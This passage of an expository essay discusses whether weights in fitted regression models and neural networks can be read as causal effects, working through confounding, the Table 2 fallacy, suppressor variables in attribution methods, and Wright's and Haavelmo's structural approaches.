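# Whether the weights of a model learned from data are causal influences or only regression coefficients

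## What a signed weight is and the two ways to read it

A weight is a number that a statistical model or neural network multiplies by the value of one variable before adding the result into another. The weight's sign determines whether an increase in the first variable raises the sum (positive) or lowers it (negative). The regression equations used in economics and medicine consist of such weights. Artificial neural networks also consist mostly of weights, and the largest have many billions. In nearly every case, a computer chooses the weights so that the model fits data.

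A weight of +0.7 from A to B in a fitted model can be read in two ways. The causal reading is that A raises B, so if someone increased A, B would increase too. The more modest reading is that cases with a higher A tend to have a higher B when the other inputs are equal, which doesn't settle whether raising A would raise B. Some statisticians hold that a fitted weight only ever supports the modest reading. Others accept the causal reading when certain assumptions about the world hold. A third position, common among people who study neural networks, is that a weight is plainly a cause inside the fitted model, whatever is true outside it.

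### How fitting chooses the number

The simplest model with weights is a weighted sum:

Ŷ = b + w₁X₁ + w₂X₂

Here X₁ and X₂ are the inputs, b is a constant, and Ŷ is the model's prediction of the outcome Y. A unit in a neural network computes the same kind of sum and applies a fixed nonlinear function to it, and the result becomes an input to further sums.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, picks the weights that make the average of (Y − Ŷ)² as small as possible. With a single input the answer is a short formula, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *A Linear "Microscope" for Interventions and Counterfactuals*, writes as

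w = Cov(X, Y) / Var(X)

The covariance in the numerator is the average product of X's and Y's deviations from their means, and it measures how far they move together. The variance in the denominator measures how much X varies. Large networks have no such formula, so their builders use gradient descent. The computer starts from arbitrary weights, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. For a linear model, this reaches the least-squares solution.

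Both procedures use only the pattern in which the variables happened to occur together, and neither includes a step in which somebody changes X and watches Y. *Comment on "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" by Leo Breiman* (Bonvini, Mishler and Kennedy, 2021) explains that least squares estimates the best linear approximation to the average of Y at each value of X, whatever shape that average has, and that the coefficients describe predictive relationships "no matter how they are causally related". It also notes that "model" has several meanings. Statisticians often mean a family of probability distributions, one of which they take to be the true source of the data. In machine learning, the word can mean the fitting procedure or the particular predictor it produces, which is the fitted model. The data-generating system is the part of the world that produced the data, such as a body,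 a brain or an economy. Using a fitted model does not commit anyone to believing that this system works the same way.

### Regression coefficient and causal coefficient

Write E[Y | X = x] for the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x. In a model with inputs X and Z, the regression coefficient of X is

E[Y | X = x + 1, Z = z] − E[Y | X = x, Z = z]

In words, it is the difference in the expected outcome between cases that differ by one unit in X and agree on Z. (In a deep network no single weight need equal such a difference. Training on squared error pulls the network as a whole towards the function E[Y | inputs], and the weights are parts of the machinery that computes it.)

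Now write do(X = x) for an intervention, meaning that somebody sets X to x from outside, regardless of what X would otherwise have been. If Z stands for all the other direct causes of Y in the model, the causal coefficient of X is

E[Y | do(X = x + 1), do(Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)]

The formulas look almost alike, and ordinary English makes them harder to tell apart. Pearl discussed this wording in *The causal interpretation of structural coefficients* (2000), a post on the blog Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice. A 1986 textbook had explained a coefficient as the change in the outcome that goes with a unit change in one input while the others are "left untouched at their original values". Pearl objected that this phrase fits neither formula. The regression coefficient describes cases where we *find* the other variables equal, while the causal coefficient describes what happens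 when we *hold* them equal, intervening on them if necessary. If we leave them untouched, they can change in response to X, so an intervention on X gives its total effect on Y, including any effect that passes through those variables.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *Understanding regression models and regression coefficients* (2013) that regression in its basic form has nothing to do with change. He was answering a colleague who wanted to say that a coefficient describes how the outcome "responds to change" in a predictor after allowing for simultaneous change in the others. Gelman described regression instead as a structured way of computing average comparisons between items that differ in one variable and match on the rest. Where the data contain no exact matches, the model uses its straight-line form to estimate the comparison.

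Pearl then joined the comments and disagreed with Gelman on one point. Gelman said that a regression coefficient has several interpretations, descriptive in some applications and causal in others. Pearl insisted that it has one meaning, the comparison of cases, and that its *value* sometimes coincides with that of a causal coefficient. He compared this to the mean and the median, which are often equal but are still different concepts. Pearl's wording is safer here because it makes the causal reading of a weight depend on a factual question, whether the two values agree in the case at hand.

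### Structural equations and causal graphs

The do-notation needs something behind it that determines what an intervention would change. In most of the literature structural equations do this job. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, introduces them with a disease of severity X and a symptom of severity Y:

Y = βX + U

In the equation Y = βX + U, X is the disease, Y is the symptom, and U is everything else that affects the symptom. Algebra also lets us solve the equation for X, which would make it look as though the symptom produced the disease. In a structural equation, however, the right-hand side determines the left. To represent an intervention on a variable, we replace that variable's equation with one that sets it to a constant, and leave every other equation alone. Setting X to x gives Y = βx + U, so raising X by one unit changes Y by β, and β is therefore a causal coefficient.

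A regression equation can look identical to a structural equation. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, explain that a regression equation describes the world as observed, while a structural equation also defines what would happen if someone replaced one of the other equations. This relies on an assumption called autonomy, that each mechanism keeps working the same way when people interfere with a different one. Wang and colleagues note that autonomy can fail. For example, giving a patient a treatment may alter how the patient behaves or reports symptoms, and then the old equation for the outcome no longer applies.

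The leftover terms also differ. The residual of a least-squares regression has zero correlation with the inputs by construction. The U in a structural equation stands for real things, such as genes or income, which may well be correlated with X. When they are, as *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (2021) observes, the structural coefficient keeps its causal meaning, but a regression of Y on X will not recover that coefficient.

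A causal graph is a drawing of the structural equations with the numbers left out. Each arrow runs from a direct cause to its effect. An arrow asserts rather little, only that there may be some influence, of a strength still to be determined. As Pearl stresses, the strong claims are in the arrows that are missing, each of which asserts that a direct influence is zero. Three arrangements matter for reading weights:

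- A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables. In an example from Wang and colleagues, motivated people are more likely to join a job-training scheme and also more likely to find work whether or not they join.
- A *mediator* lies on the route from cause to effect: a drug causes weight gain, and the weight gain raises blood pressure.
- A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Two coin tosses are independent, but once we learn that at least one came up tails, the result of one coin carries information about the other.

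Mediators make "A raises B" ambiguous even when everyone agrees on the causes. *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (Shimokawa, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary for linear systems. The direct effect is the coefficient on the single arrow from X to Y. Each indirect route contributes the product of the coefficients along it, and the total effect is the sum over all routes, including the direct one. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 2 units directly but also adds 3 kilos of body weight, and each kilo raises pressure by 1 unit. The drug's direct effect is −2 and its total effect is −2 + 3 × 1 = +1, so the two causal effects have opposite signs.

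### A weight with the wrong sign

Confounding can do something worse, and a small example shows the whole mechanism. It uses the basic three-variable graph from Pearl's "Microscope" paper, with numbers put in. Let Z and U be independent, normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

X = Z + U
Y = X − 3Z + E

where E is independent noise, also with variance 1. For a story, take Z to be how ill a patient is, X the dose the doctor prescribes, and Y the patient's recovery. Sicker patients get more of the drug. Each unit of drug improves recovery by 1, and each unit of illness worsens it by 3.

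Suppose an analyst has records of X and Y only. The least-squares weight needs two quantities:

Var(X) = Var(Z) + Var(U) = 1 + 1 = 2

Cov(X, Y) = Var(X) − 3 Cov(X, Z) = 2 − 3 × 1 = −1

So the weight is −1/2. On these records the drug looks harmful.

Next suppose the analyst also has Z. The covariance of Z and Y is Cov(Z, X) − 3 Var(Z) = 1 − 3 = −2, and the two-input formula for the weight on X gives

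[Var(Z) Cov(X, Y) − Cov(Z, Y) Cov(X, Z)] / [Var(X) Var(Z) − Cov(X, Z)²]
= [1 × (−1) − (−2) × 1] / [2 × 1 − 1²] = 1

The weight on Z comes out at −3 by the same route, so the regression on both inputs reproduces the equation that generated Y.

An intervention that sets the dose to x replaces the equation X = Z + U with X = x, so Y = x − 3Z + E. Setting the dose doesn't change how ill people are, so Z still averages 0 and E[Y | do(X = x)] = x. Raising the dose by one unit therefore raises recovery by one unit. In observational data, however, a high dose is evidence of a sick patient. Among patients found with dose x, Z averages x/2, so Y averages x − 3x/2 = −x/2. The one-input model leaves −3Z + E in its structural error, which has a covariance of −3 with X. Least squares divides this covariance by the variance of X, which is 2, and adds the result to the causal effect, giving a weight of 1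 + (−3)/2 = −0.5.

There is no mistake in the fitting here, and more data would only pin down −0.5 more precisely. It really is the best weight for predicting recovery from dose alone, as the average squared errors show:

| Prediction of Y | Average squared error |
| --- | --- |
| −0.5X (least squares on X alone) | 5.5 |
| 0 (the average, ignoring X) | 6 |
| +1X (the true causal coefficient) | 10 |
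| X − 3Z (least squares on X and Z) | 1 |

With the dose as the only input, the causally correct weight of +1 predicts worse than ignoring the dose altogether, so training moves the weight away from it. Starting at +1 with a step size of 0.1, gradient descent takes the weight to 0.4, then 0.04, then −0.176, and on towards −0.5.

Adding inputs does not always fix this, and some additions do harm. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports a simulation from a known causal graph in which every coefficient was 1. A linear model with five inputs accounted for 94% of the variance, with weights of 0.329, 0.323, −0.327, 0.342 and 0.334. The last three inputs do not cause Y, but their weights are about as large in magnitude as those of the other two, and one is negative even though the system contains no negative influence.

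Bonvini and colleagues give a still simpler case. If Y causes X and X does not cause Y, a model that predicts Y from X will usually have a non-zero weight on X, but it is wrong to read that weight as the influence of X on Y.

### Levels of question, and when data can settle them

Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) treat formally in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. *Association* questions are about which things go together, such as what we can infer about a disease from a symptom. *Intervention* questions are about what an action would do, such as whether my headache will go if I take aspirin. *Counterfactual* questions are about a particular case whose outcome is already known, such as whether it was the aspirin that stopped my headache.

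The regression coefficient belongs to the level of association and the causal coefficient to the level of intervention. Counterfactuals are easy to confuse with interventions, and Wang and colleagues repeat an example that separates them. Someone offers you $10,000 if you correctly call a coin toss. You call heads and lose. As a policy, calling heads is no better or worse than calling tails, so the interventional effect is zero. But this coin came up tails, so you would have won $10,000 if you had called tails. In the dose example, a patient with X = 1 and Y = −4 would have had Y = −3 at a dose of 2. This counterfactual is easy to compute only because the linear equation makes every patient respond identically, which real patients may not do.

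Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, data from one level can almost never answer questions at a higher one. For all but a vanishingly small set of systems, the observational data are compatible with more than one answer about interventions. This remains true for flexible models. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) considers causal models whose equations are neural networks and shows that, for any system of structural equations, some model of this kind matches it at all three levels. But many others match the observational data equally well and differ on interventions, so fitting a model to those data gives no reason to expect the right one.

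The term for what is missing is identifiability. In Pearl's definition, a quantity is identifiable under a set of assumptions if any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same distribution of observed data also agree on the quantity. The dose records show how it can fail. An analyst who has only X and Y observes variances of 2 and 6 and a covariance of −1. At least three systems produce exactly that normal distribution:

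- the one above, with illness unrecorded, where the effect of X on Y is +1;
- one with no confounder, Y = −0.5X + noise, where the effect is −0.5;
- one in which Y causes X, X = −Y/6 + noise, where X has no effect on Y.

A million more records of X and Y would not separate them. If we also measure Z and assume that the original graph is right, the effect is identifiable and equals +1.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), who apply the same vocabulary to the insides of language models in *Position*, compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at the filings and weighing them can't show which one is magnetised, so someone has to test them with a magnet.

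### Two systems, two questions

So far "cause" has meant cause in the data-generating system. But people can also intervene on a fitted model. In the one-input model of the dose records, Ŷ = −0.5X, entering a dose one unit higher lowers the output by 0.5. This is an effect of an intervention in the full sense, because somebody set the input and the output changed as a result. The same is true of the units inside a network. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions on single neurons of an artificial network reveal causal links to downstream neurons, and so reproduce the network's own wiring.

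A weight can therefore be a cause in two senses. It is a cause in the data-generating system if changing X would change Y in the direction of the sign, and a cause in the fitted model if changing the input would change the prediction. The weight of −0.5 is a cause in the fitted model but not in the system that generated the patients' data.

Which of the two readings matters depends on who is asking. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) contrasts loan applicants, who want to know why a lender's model made its prediction, with biologists, who fit a model to learn about the biology. For purposes like the biologists', *FADO* (2026), a method for estimating causal effects from tables of data, labels predictive and causal features separately. A feature counts as predictive if it scores high on a standard measure of its contribution to a model's predictions, and as causal if intervening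 on it in the data-generating process would change the outcome.

In practice, people move from one question to the other without saying so. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how this happens in business research, where a statement about how inputs map to the prediction Ŷ becomes a statement about the outcome Y, often just because the word "predicted" is dropped. Experimenting on the model does not by itself show what causes the outcome. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) examines the common practice of changing one input and recording how far the prediction moves. It classes the result as associational and works out the conditions under which the result would also indicate that the input is a direct cause of the real outcome. An analyst who ran that test on the dose model would get −0.5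 every time, while a doctor who gave each patient one more unit would see recovery rise by 1.

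## The view that fitted weights are only regression coefficients

### Freedman on path models

Much of the case for the modest reading comes from the statistician David Freedman, who made it against path models. A path model is a set of linked regression equations drawn as a diagram of arrows, and sociologists were using such models to work out what determines people's education, jobs and incomes. Freedman (1987), in *As Others See Us*, imagines an investigator who takes a large random sample of people and fits

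log(income) = a + b × education + error

The line fits well, the errors follow the normal curve, and the estimate of b is 0.05. The investigator concludes that another year of school would raise people's incomes by 5% on average.

Freedman objects that nothing in the fit supports this conclusion, nor would finding 0.05 again in other years or countries. The conclusion needs a theory of how the data arose. The data must have arisen as if from an experiment in which each person was assigned some amount of schooling, and their log income was set to a + b × education plus noise unrelated to schooling. Then sending someone back to school would not change the noise, and log income would change by b. But this isn't true, because family background affects both schooling and income. The investigator therefore adds family background to the equation, plus a second equation in which family background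 explains schooling. Freedman asks how anyone knows that these equations are right, since they still omit age, sex and ability.

One could keep adding variables, but doing so properly requires knowing which variables matter, their causal order, and the shape of their relationships. Freedman thought that social science could not reliably supply this knowledge, and that statistical methods need it before they can start. The causal assumptions are, in his words, "inputs to the statistical analysis rather than outputs". Given a causal diagram, the analysis can estimate a coefficient or test whether it is zero, but it leaves most of the diagram untested. He contrasted this with Gauss's use of least squares to find the lost asteroid Ceres. Gauss took his equations from Newtonian mechanics, and astronomers found Ceres where he predicted.

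A fitted weight depends on the shape of the relationship as well as on which variables the model includes. If X is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and Y = X², X determines Y completely, yet the least-squares weight on X in a linear regression is 0.

Freedman's real example was a book by Keith Hope, which used a path model to compare social mobility in Scotland and the United States. Hope put the direct effect of education on occupation at about 0.47 in both countries, and drew conclusions about which country was more meritocratic from fairly small differences between other coefficients. Hope had earlier included variables for personality and qualifications, which reduced the coefficient from 0.47 to 0.23. Both numbers are correct summaries of the same boys' records. Choosing one of them as the effect of schooling requires a theory of how boys get jobs, and Freedman could not find such a theory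 in the book.

Freedman (1997), in *From Association to Causation via Regression*, separates three uses of a regression equation: to summarise data, to predict, and to predict what an intervention would do. In the first two, only the weighted sum matters and the individual coefficients "fade into the background", but the third requires the individual coefficient to be right. Fitting a model optimises only the accuracy of the sum, so it doesn't ensure that the individual weights are right for predicting interventions. Freedman noted that the main economic forecasting groups made similar forecasts, while their models often disagreed sharply about what a given policy would do.

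In an older study, published in 1899, Udny Yule examined whether supporting poor people in England outside the poorhouse ("outrelief") created more paupers. He regressed the change in the number of paupers on the change in the ratio of outrelief to poorhouse relief, with population and the proportion of old people as further inputs. For metropolitan districts, the weight on the relief ratio was 0.755 in the 1870s and 0.324 in the 1880s, while the weight on the proportion of old people went from −0.022 to 1.37. Freedman doubted that coefficients this unstable describe anything beyond Yule's data. He added that the causation could run the other way, since a district with many paupers may run out of room in its poorhouse and give more outrelief as a result. Yule cautioned in a footnote: "Strictly, for 'due to' read 'associated with.'"

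Freedman illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with invented but plausible rates of cervical cancer: 100 per 100,000 among all women, and 80 per 100,000 among women who have had neither herpes nor chlamydia. These rates do not show whether eliminating both infections would lower the overall rate to 80. Epidemiologists at the time favoured the view that both infections are only markers of exposure to the virus HPV, in which case eliminating them would hardly change the rate.

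Freedman accepted that observational data can sometimes support a causal conclusion. He found the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer compelling because it came from many different kinds of study, including animal experiments and comparisons of twins. He objected to inferring from an equation's good fit that its coefficients measure causal effects, and that objection seems to me hard to answer.

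### The Table 2 fallacy

Even if the sceptic accepts the whole causal graph, the weights of a single model can differ in what they mean. Medical papers often list a regression's coefficients in their second table, with the treatment or exposure of interest next to age, sex and the other variables the researchers adjusted for. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) gave that name to the habit of interpreting every coefficient in the table in the same way.

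In the dose example, sicker patients receive more of a drug, and regressing recovery Y on dose X and illness Z gives Y = X − 3Z. No variable lies between dose and recovery, so the weight of +1 on X is the drug's total effect. The weight of −3 on Z is only the direct effect of illness. One more unit of illness also brings one more unit of the drug, which raises recovery by 1, so the total effect of illness is −3 + 1 × 1 = −2. A regression of recovery on illness alone gives −2. Both numbers are correct: −3 is the effect of changing illness while holding the dose fixed, and −2 is the effect when the dose changes with illness. The analyst's choice of inputs determines which one the regression gives. *The Table 2 Fallacy*, a page from the causal-graph tool DAGitty, describes the mistake of including Z to get X's effect right and then reading Z's coefficient as Z's total effect too.

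Westreich and Greenland use the example of a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke, with smoking and age as confounders. In their first graph, age affects smoking, and both affect HIV infection and stroke. The HIV coefficient is then a total effect, but the smoking coefficient excludes smoking's effect through HIV, and the age coefficient excludes age's effects through smoking or HIV. Their second graph adds an unmeasured cause of both smoking and stroke. The HIV coefficient is still a total effect, because adjusting for smoking blocks the new path between HIV and stroke. The smoking coefficient is now confounded by the unmeasured cause. The age coefficient is confounded too, because the model adjusts for smoking, which is a collider for age and the unmeasured cause.

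The errors can be large enough to give one weight the wrong sign, even when another weight in the same fit is a correct causal coefficient. In the dose example, suppose an unrecorded trait V accounts for half of the variance of illness and also adds 8V to recovery. The weight on the drug stays at its correct value of +1, but the weight on illness changes from its correct value of −3 to −3 + 8 × ½ = +1.

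Westreich and Greenland recommend reporting only the coefficient of main interest, or fitting a separate model for each effect. *Revisiting the Table 2 fallacy* uses records of nearly three million Californian births to illustrate the fallacy, which it describes as still common. Westreich and Greenland are not sceptics in Freedman's sense, since they accept that the HIV coefficient is causal if the graph is right. Freedman doubted even that a direct effect means much, because if illness raises the dose, it is unclear how anyone could raise illness and keep the dose fixed. In structural equations, the formal answer is to replace the equation for the dose. That may not be possible in practice, and Westreich and Greenland point out that nobody can hold people's smoking and HIV status constant while they age.

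### Large weights on inputs without any signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that a model can give weight to an input that does not vary with the outcome, unlike the inputs in the examples so far. They were writing for brain researchers, who often train a classifier to tell what a person is doing or seeing from many recording channels, and then assume that the relevant activity is in the channels with large weights.

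Their simplest case has two channels. The first records the signal of interest s plus a distractor d, such as the heartbeat, and the second records only the distractor:

x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

The best weights are [1, −1], because x₁ − x₂ = s exactly. The second channel gets a weight of the same magnitude as the first, though it contains no signal. An input like this, which has no association with the target but gets a weight because it cancels noise in another input, is called a suppressor variable.

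The −1 is still a valid regression coefficient. Among cases with x₁ = 5, the signal is 2 when x₂ = 3 and 1 when x₂ = 4. The signal and distractor are unrelated across all cases, but they become related when x₁ is held fixed, because x₁ is a collider.

A suppressor's weight can also be positive, and larger than the weight on the informative channel. In a second example, the two classes have means of +1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and the same mean on x₂. Within each class, the noise has variance 1.02 on x₁ and 0.15 on x₂, with covariance −0.30. The optimal linear classifier uses weights in the proportion [1, 2]. Adding 2x₂ to x₁ leaves the distance between the class means at 3, while the noise variance falls:

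1.02 + 4 × 0.15 + 4 × (−0.30) = 0.42

In Haufe and colleagues' data, the correlation with the class was 0.83 for x₁, 0.04 for x₂ and 0.92 for the classifier's output. x₂ is useless by itself, but it has twice the weight of x₁ and improves the classifier.

### From weights to patterns

Haufe and colleagues attribute the problem to the direction of the model. A *backward* model computes the target from the data, as in ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Classifiers and most regressions work this way. A *forward* model expresses the data in terms of the target, with one equation for each channel (x₁ = a₁s + noise, x₂ = a₂s + noise). Here a₁ and a₂ form the *pattern*, which gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. The weights of a backward model have to both pick up the signal and cancel the noise, and nobody can tell from a single weight how much of it serves each purpose.

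For linear models there is an exact conversion. With one target it is

a = Σₓw / Var(ŝ)

where w is the list of weights and Σₓ is the table of variances and covariances of the channels. In the second example, the variance of x₁ over both classes together is 1.02 + 1.5² = 3.27, so the product Σₓw has the entries

x₁: 3.27 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 2.67
x₂: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The variance of the output is also 2.67, so the pattern is [1, 0], with zero for the uninformative channel. Weights and patterns are proportional only if the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in brain recordings.

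To test the conversion, Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 data sets, each with 1,000 measurements on an 8 × 8 grid of channels. The signal appeared in the two left-hand corners and a much stronger distractor in the two upper corners. The classifiers consistently put large weights in the upper right corner, which contained the distractor but no signal. The correlation between the weights and the true pattern was 0.44 for a plain classifier. Penalties on the size of the weights raised it to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty, while the converted patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern.

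The pattern is not a causal quantity either. The conversion gives the same numbers as regressing each channel on the model's output. Haufe and colleagues show that, for a least-squares model, these numbers are proportional to each channel's covariance with the target. In their simulation, the covariances did as well as the patterns. A covariance doesn't show which variable influences the other, or whether a third influences both. If two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include the channels of the other, and no analysis of the recordings can show whether the processes are linked naturally or only by the experiment's design.

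In the dose example, the conversion brings confounding back into weights that were correct causal coefficients. The weights were 1 for the drug and −3 for illness. Multiplying by the covariances gives 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1 for the drug and 1 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −2 for illness, and dividing by the output's variance of 5 gives a pattern of −0.2 and −0.4. The drug's entry is now negative because of the confounding, even though the drug helps.

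Patterns do better in electroencephalography (EEG) because physics justifies the missing assumption. Electrical activity in the brain produces the voltages on the scalp, and contributions from different places add up linearly, so a forward model of EEG follows the real direction of influence. Freedman's point still applies, but here the assumption is well founded. In a five-minute recording of a resting person, a single source in the brain accounted for each pattern almost perfectly (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98) but accounted for the weights poorly (0.27 to 0.56).

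### Suppressors in explanations of neural networks

Deep networks have too many weights to read one by one, so people use feature attribution methods, which score each input's importance to the model or to a particular prediction. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to these scores in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They propose a minimum requirement, the *statistical association property*, that any feature a method gives non-zero importance should have a statistical association with the target. They collect proofs that many popular methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, SHAP and permutation importance, violate this requirement in the two-channel examples. For a linear model, several gradient-based methods return the weights themselves, including those on suppressors.

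The usual check on an attribution method does not detect this. Researchers remove the features with high scores and see whether the model gets worse, and removing a suppressor does make it worse. In the Gaussian example, the correlation is 0.92 for a classifier with x₂ and 0.83 for one without it, so a method that gives x₂ a high score passes the check.

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, tried to carry the pattern idea over to non-linear models. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the network around one input, as LIME does, and then converts the weights of that approximation into a pattern using nearby training data. A small example shows the aim. Two independent signals s₁ and s₂ determine the class by whether their signs agree, and the three inputs are

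x₁ = s₁ + d, x₂ = s₂ − d, x₃ = d

The best classifier takes the sign of (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃). The slope of that product with respect to x₃ is s₁ − s₂, which is almost never zero, so gradient methods credit the pure distractor. PatternLocal brings its score to about zero. (The association property itself doesn't separate the inputs here. Taken singly, x₁ and x₂ are just as unrelated to the class as x₃ is, and a definition for such cases would have to consider features jointly.)

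For larger tests, Gjølbye and colleagues used 40,000 artificial 64 × 64-pixel images whose class depended on Tetris-like shapes against a noisy background. Smoothing the noise turned background pixels into suppressors. They trained networks to at least 90% accuracy and measured how closely each method's importance map matched the true position of the shapes. PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods when the class depended on a combination of two shapes, and when the shapes moved and rotated over unsmoothed noise. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, it beat the other attribution methods but did no better than two simple edge detectors, and sometimes did worse.

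That last result also shows a limitation of the test, which scores methods on finding the object that defines the class rather than on explaining the classifier. An edge detector uses only the image, so it cannot be describing what the network does. Gjølbye and colleagues also tuned every method against the known answers, which nobody can do with real data. On brain scans with artificial lesions, where edges were less clear, the edge detectors failed in the examples shown, and PatternLocal's maps matched the lesions better than LIME's.

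*Feature salience* (2026), from the same group, raises a more basic doubt about attribution maps. The researchers trained networks on three versions of an image task: one without watermarks, one with watermarks correlated with the class, and one with watermarks unrelated to it. If attribution methods followed what a network had learned, they should have given the watermark importance mainly in the second version. Instead, they behaved much like edge detectors, and gave watermarks substantially less importance when smaller numbers stood for brighter pixels. The researchers conclude that visual prominence at test time affects the scores more than learned associations do. If so, suppressors are only part of the problem, and some attribution maps are poor guides even to the model itself.

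### What a suppressor's weight does describe

Someone studying the model rather than the brain can accept all of these calculations and still deny that the weight of −1 on x₂ is misleading. Inside the fitted model the weight is a cause, because raising x₂ alone by one unit lowers the output by one. Haufe's group largely agrees. In their 2013 paper they stress that such weights are not a sign of bad estimation, because the model cannot filter out noise without them, and in their 2026 paper they accept that attributions to suppressors are relevant to changing a model's output.

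This defence of the weight is correct, but it supports no claim about the system that produced the data. It also depends on changing one input by itself, which may never happen outside the computer. If the heartbeat gets stronger in the two-channel example, x₁ and x₂ rise together, and the large weight on the heartbeat channel keeps the classifier's output unchanged.

An input's role in the model also cannot be determined from its weight alone. The same weights, [1, −1], would fit two independent inputs whose difference is the target. In that case x₂ is not a suppressor, because higher values of x₂ go with lower values of the target. The model is identical in the two cases, and only the data differ. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model with a non-zero weight on a protected attribute such as sex. An auditor who has only the weights cannot tell whether the model is using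 an association between sex and job performance or using the attribute to remove an irrelevant difference between men and women from some other input.

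## The view that weights are causal when stated assumptions hold

Freedman objected that regression requires causal assumptions and cannot establish them. The people who first interpreted fitted coefficients as causal had said much the same. But they thought that researchers often know enough about a system to supply the assumptions, and they worked out what a weight means under those assumptions. Their results assume that the causal graph is known. Whether researchers can infer an unknown graph from data is a separate problem.

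### Wright's path coefficients

The American geneticist Sewall Wright developed *path analysis* around 1920 to study heredity. In his 1921 paper, whose opening appears in *Sewall Wright, path analysis and d-separation* (2016), he pointed out that a correlation "gives merely the resultant of all connecting paths of influence". Wright found the influence along each path separately by combining the correlations with what he already knew about the causes.

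A *path coefficient* is the weight on one arrow of the graph, with every variable measured in units of its own standard deviation. Dong (2024), in *Wright's path analysis*, works through an example in which Wright asked how far heredity and environment determine the coat colour of guinea pigs. Three arrows run into each animal's colour: from its heredity, from the environment it shared with its litter, and from irregularities in its development. Call their coefficients h, e and d. When independent causes fully determine a variable, the squares of their coefficients add up to 1, so

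h² + e² + d² = 1

Wright's other rule was that the correlation between two variables is a sum over the paths connecting them, with each path contributing the product of its coefficients. One path between littermates runs through their shared environment and contributes e × e. Two more run through their parents. If b is the coefficient from parent to germ cell and a the one from germ cell to offspring, each of these contributes h × a × b × b × a × h, and the littermates' correlation is

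r = e² + 2h²a²b²

Wright derived a and b from Mendel's laws, measured the correlations in his animals, and solved for the remaining values. In a randomly mating stock, heredity accounted for 42.2% of the variation in colour, developmental irregularity for 57.5%, and the shared environment for almost none.

Causal weights can differ greatly from ordinary regression coefficients, as a second example shows. Wright, in *Statistical Methods in Biology*, used intelligence tests of about 100 Californian children living with their own parents and about 200 adopted in infancy. Regressing the child's IQ on the parents' IQ and a grade for the home environment gave the environment a weight of +0.35 among the adopted children and −0.13 among those living with their own parents. Wright accepted these as prediction equations but wrote that "we have no right to put any biological interpretation on them".

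In his graph for the adopted children, the child's heredity has no link to the home, because nobody had placed the children by intelligence. The adoptive parents' IQ affects the child's IQ only through the home environment. The environment's path coefficient is then its correlation with the child's IQ, 0.29. The graph also implies that parental IQ and home environment correlate at 0.23/0.29 = 0.79, close to the 0.86 measured in the other group.

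For children living with their own parents, heredity is an unmeasured cause that correlates with both inputs. Wright therefore had four equations for five unknowns, and he said that no interpretation was possible without further data. He got a fifth equation by assuming that the home environment affects both groups of children alike. The solution gives the environment a coefficient of about +0.27, compared with −0.13 in the regression. The +0.27 would also be wrong if the home affected the two groups differently.

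### Haavelmo's planner

In an economy, influence often runs both ways. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo wrote down the simplest such case in 1943, and Bjerkholt (2010), in *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference*, reproduces the equations:

Y = aX + ε₁
X = bY + ε₂

The disturbances ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, with variances σ₁² and σ₂². A regression of Y on X does not give a. It gives

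(bσ₁² + aσ₂²) / (b²σ₁² + σ₂²)

With a = 0.5, b = −1 and both variances equal to 1, the slope is (−1 + 0.5)/(1 + 1) = −0.25. Raising X raises Y, but the fitted weight is negative because anything else that raises Y also lowers X.

Haavelmo used an example of government planning to explain what a is for. In a simplified version, household consumption is 0.6 times national income plus a constant and a disturbance, and income is consumption plus investment. If investment varies at random, and by as much as the disturbance does, regressing consumption on income gives 0.8, because an unexplained rise in consumption also raises income. A forecaster predicting consumption from an observed income figure should use 0.8. But if the government adjusts its spending to hold income at a chosen level, it replaces the equation for income and leaves the equation for consumption unchanged, so raising income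 by 100 raises consumption by 60. Haavelmo's colleague Jakob Marschak called the forecaster's problem "meteorological" and the government's "engineering".

The calculation assumes autonomy, meaning that households keep behaving as before when the government steps in. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, illustrated the idea with a car. Someone who tests a car on a flat, dry road can chart its top speed against the pressure on the throttle and use the chart to drive at a chosen speed. The chart may be very accurate, but it stops working when any part of the car changes, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics still hold. Haavelmo called finding autonomous relations an art that takes intuition and factual knowledge, and he did not think that statistics could pick them out.

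### What a structural equation asserts

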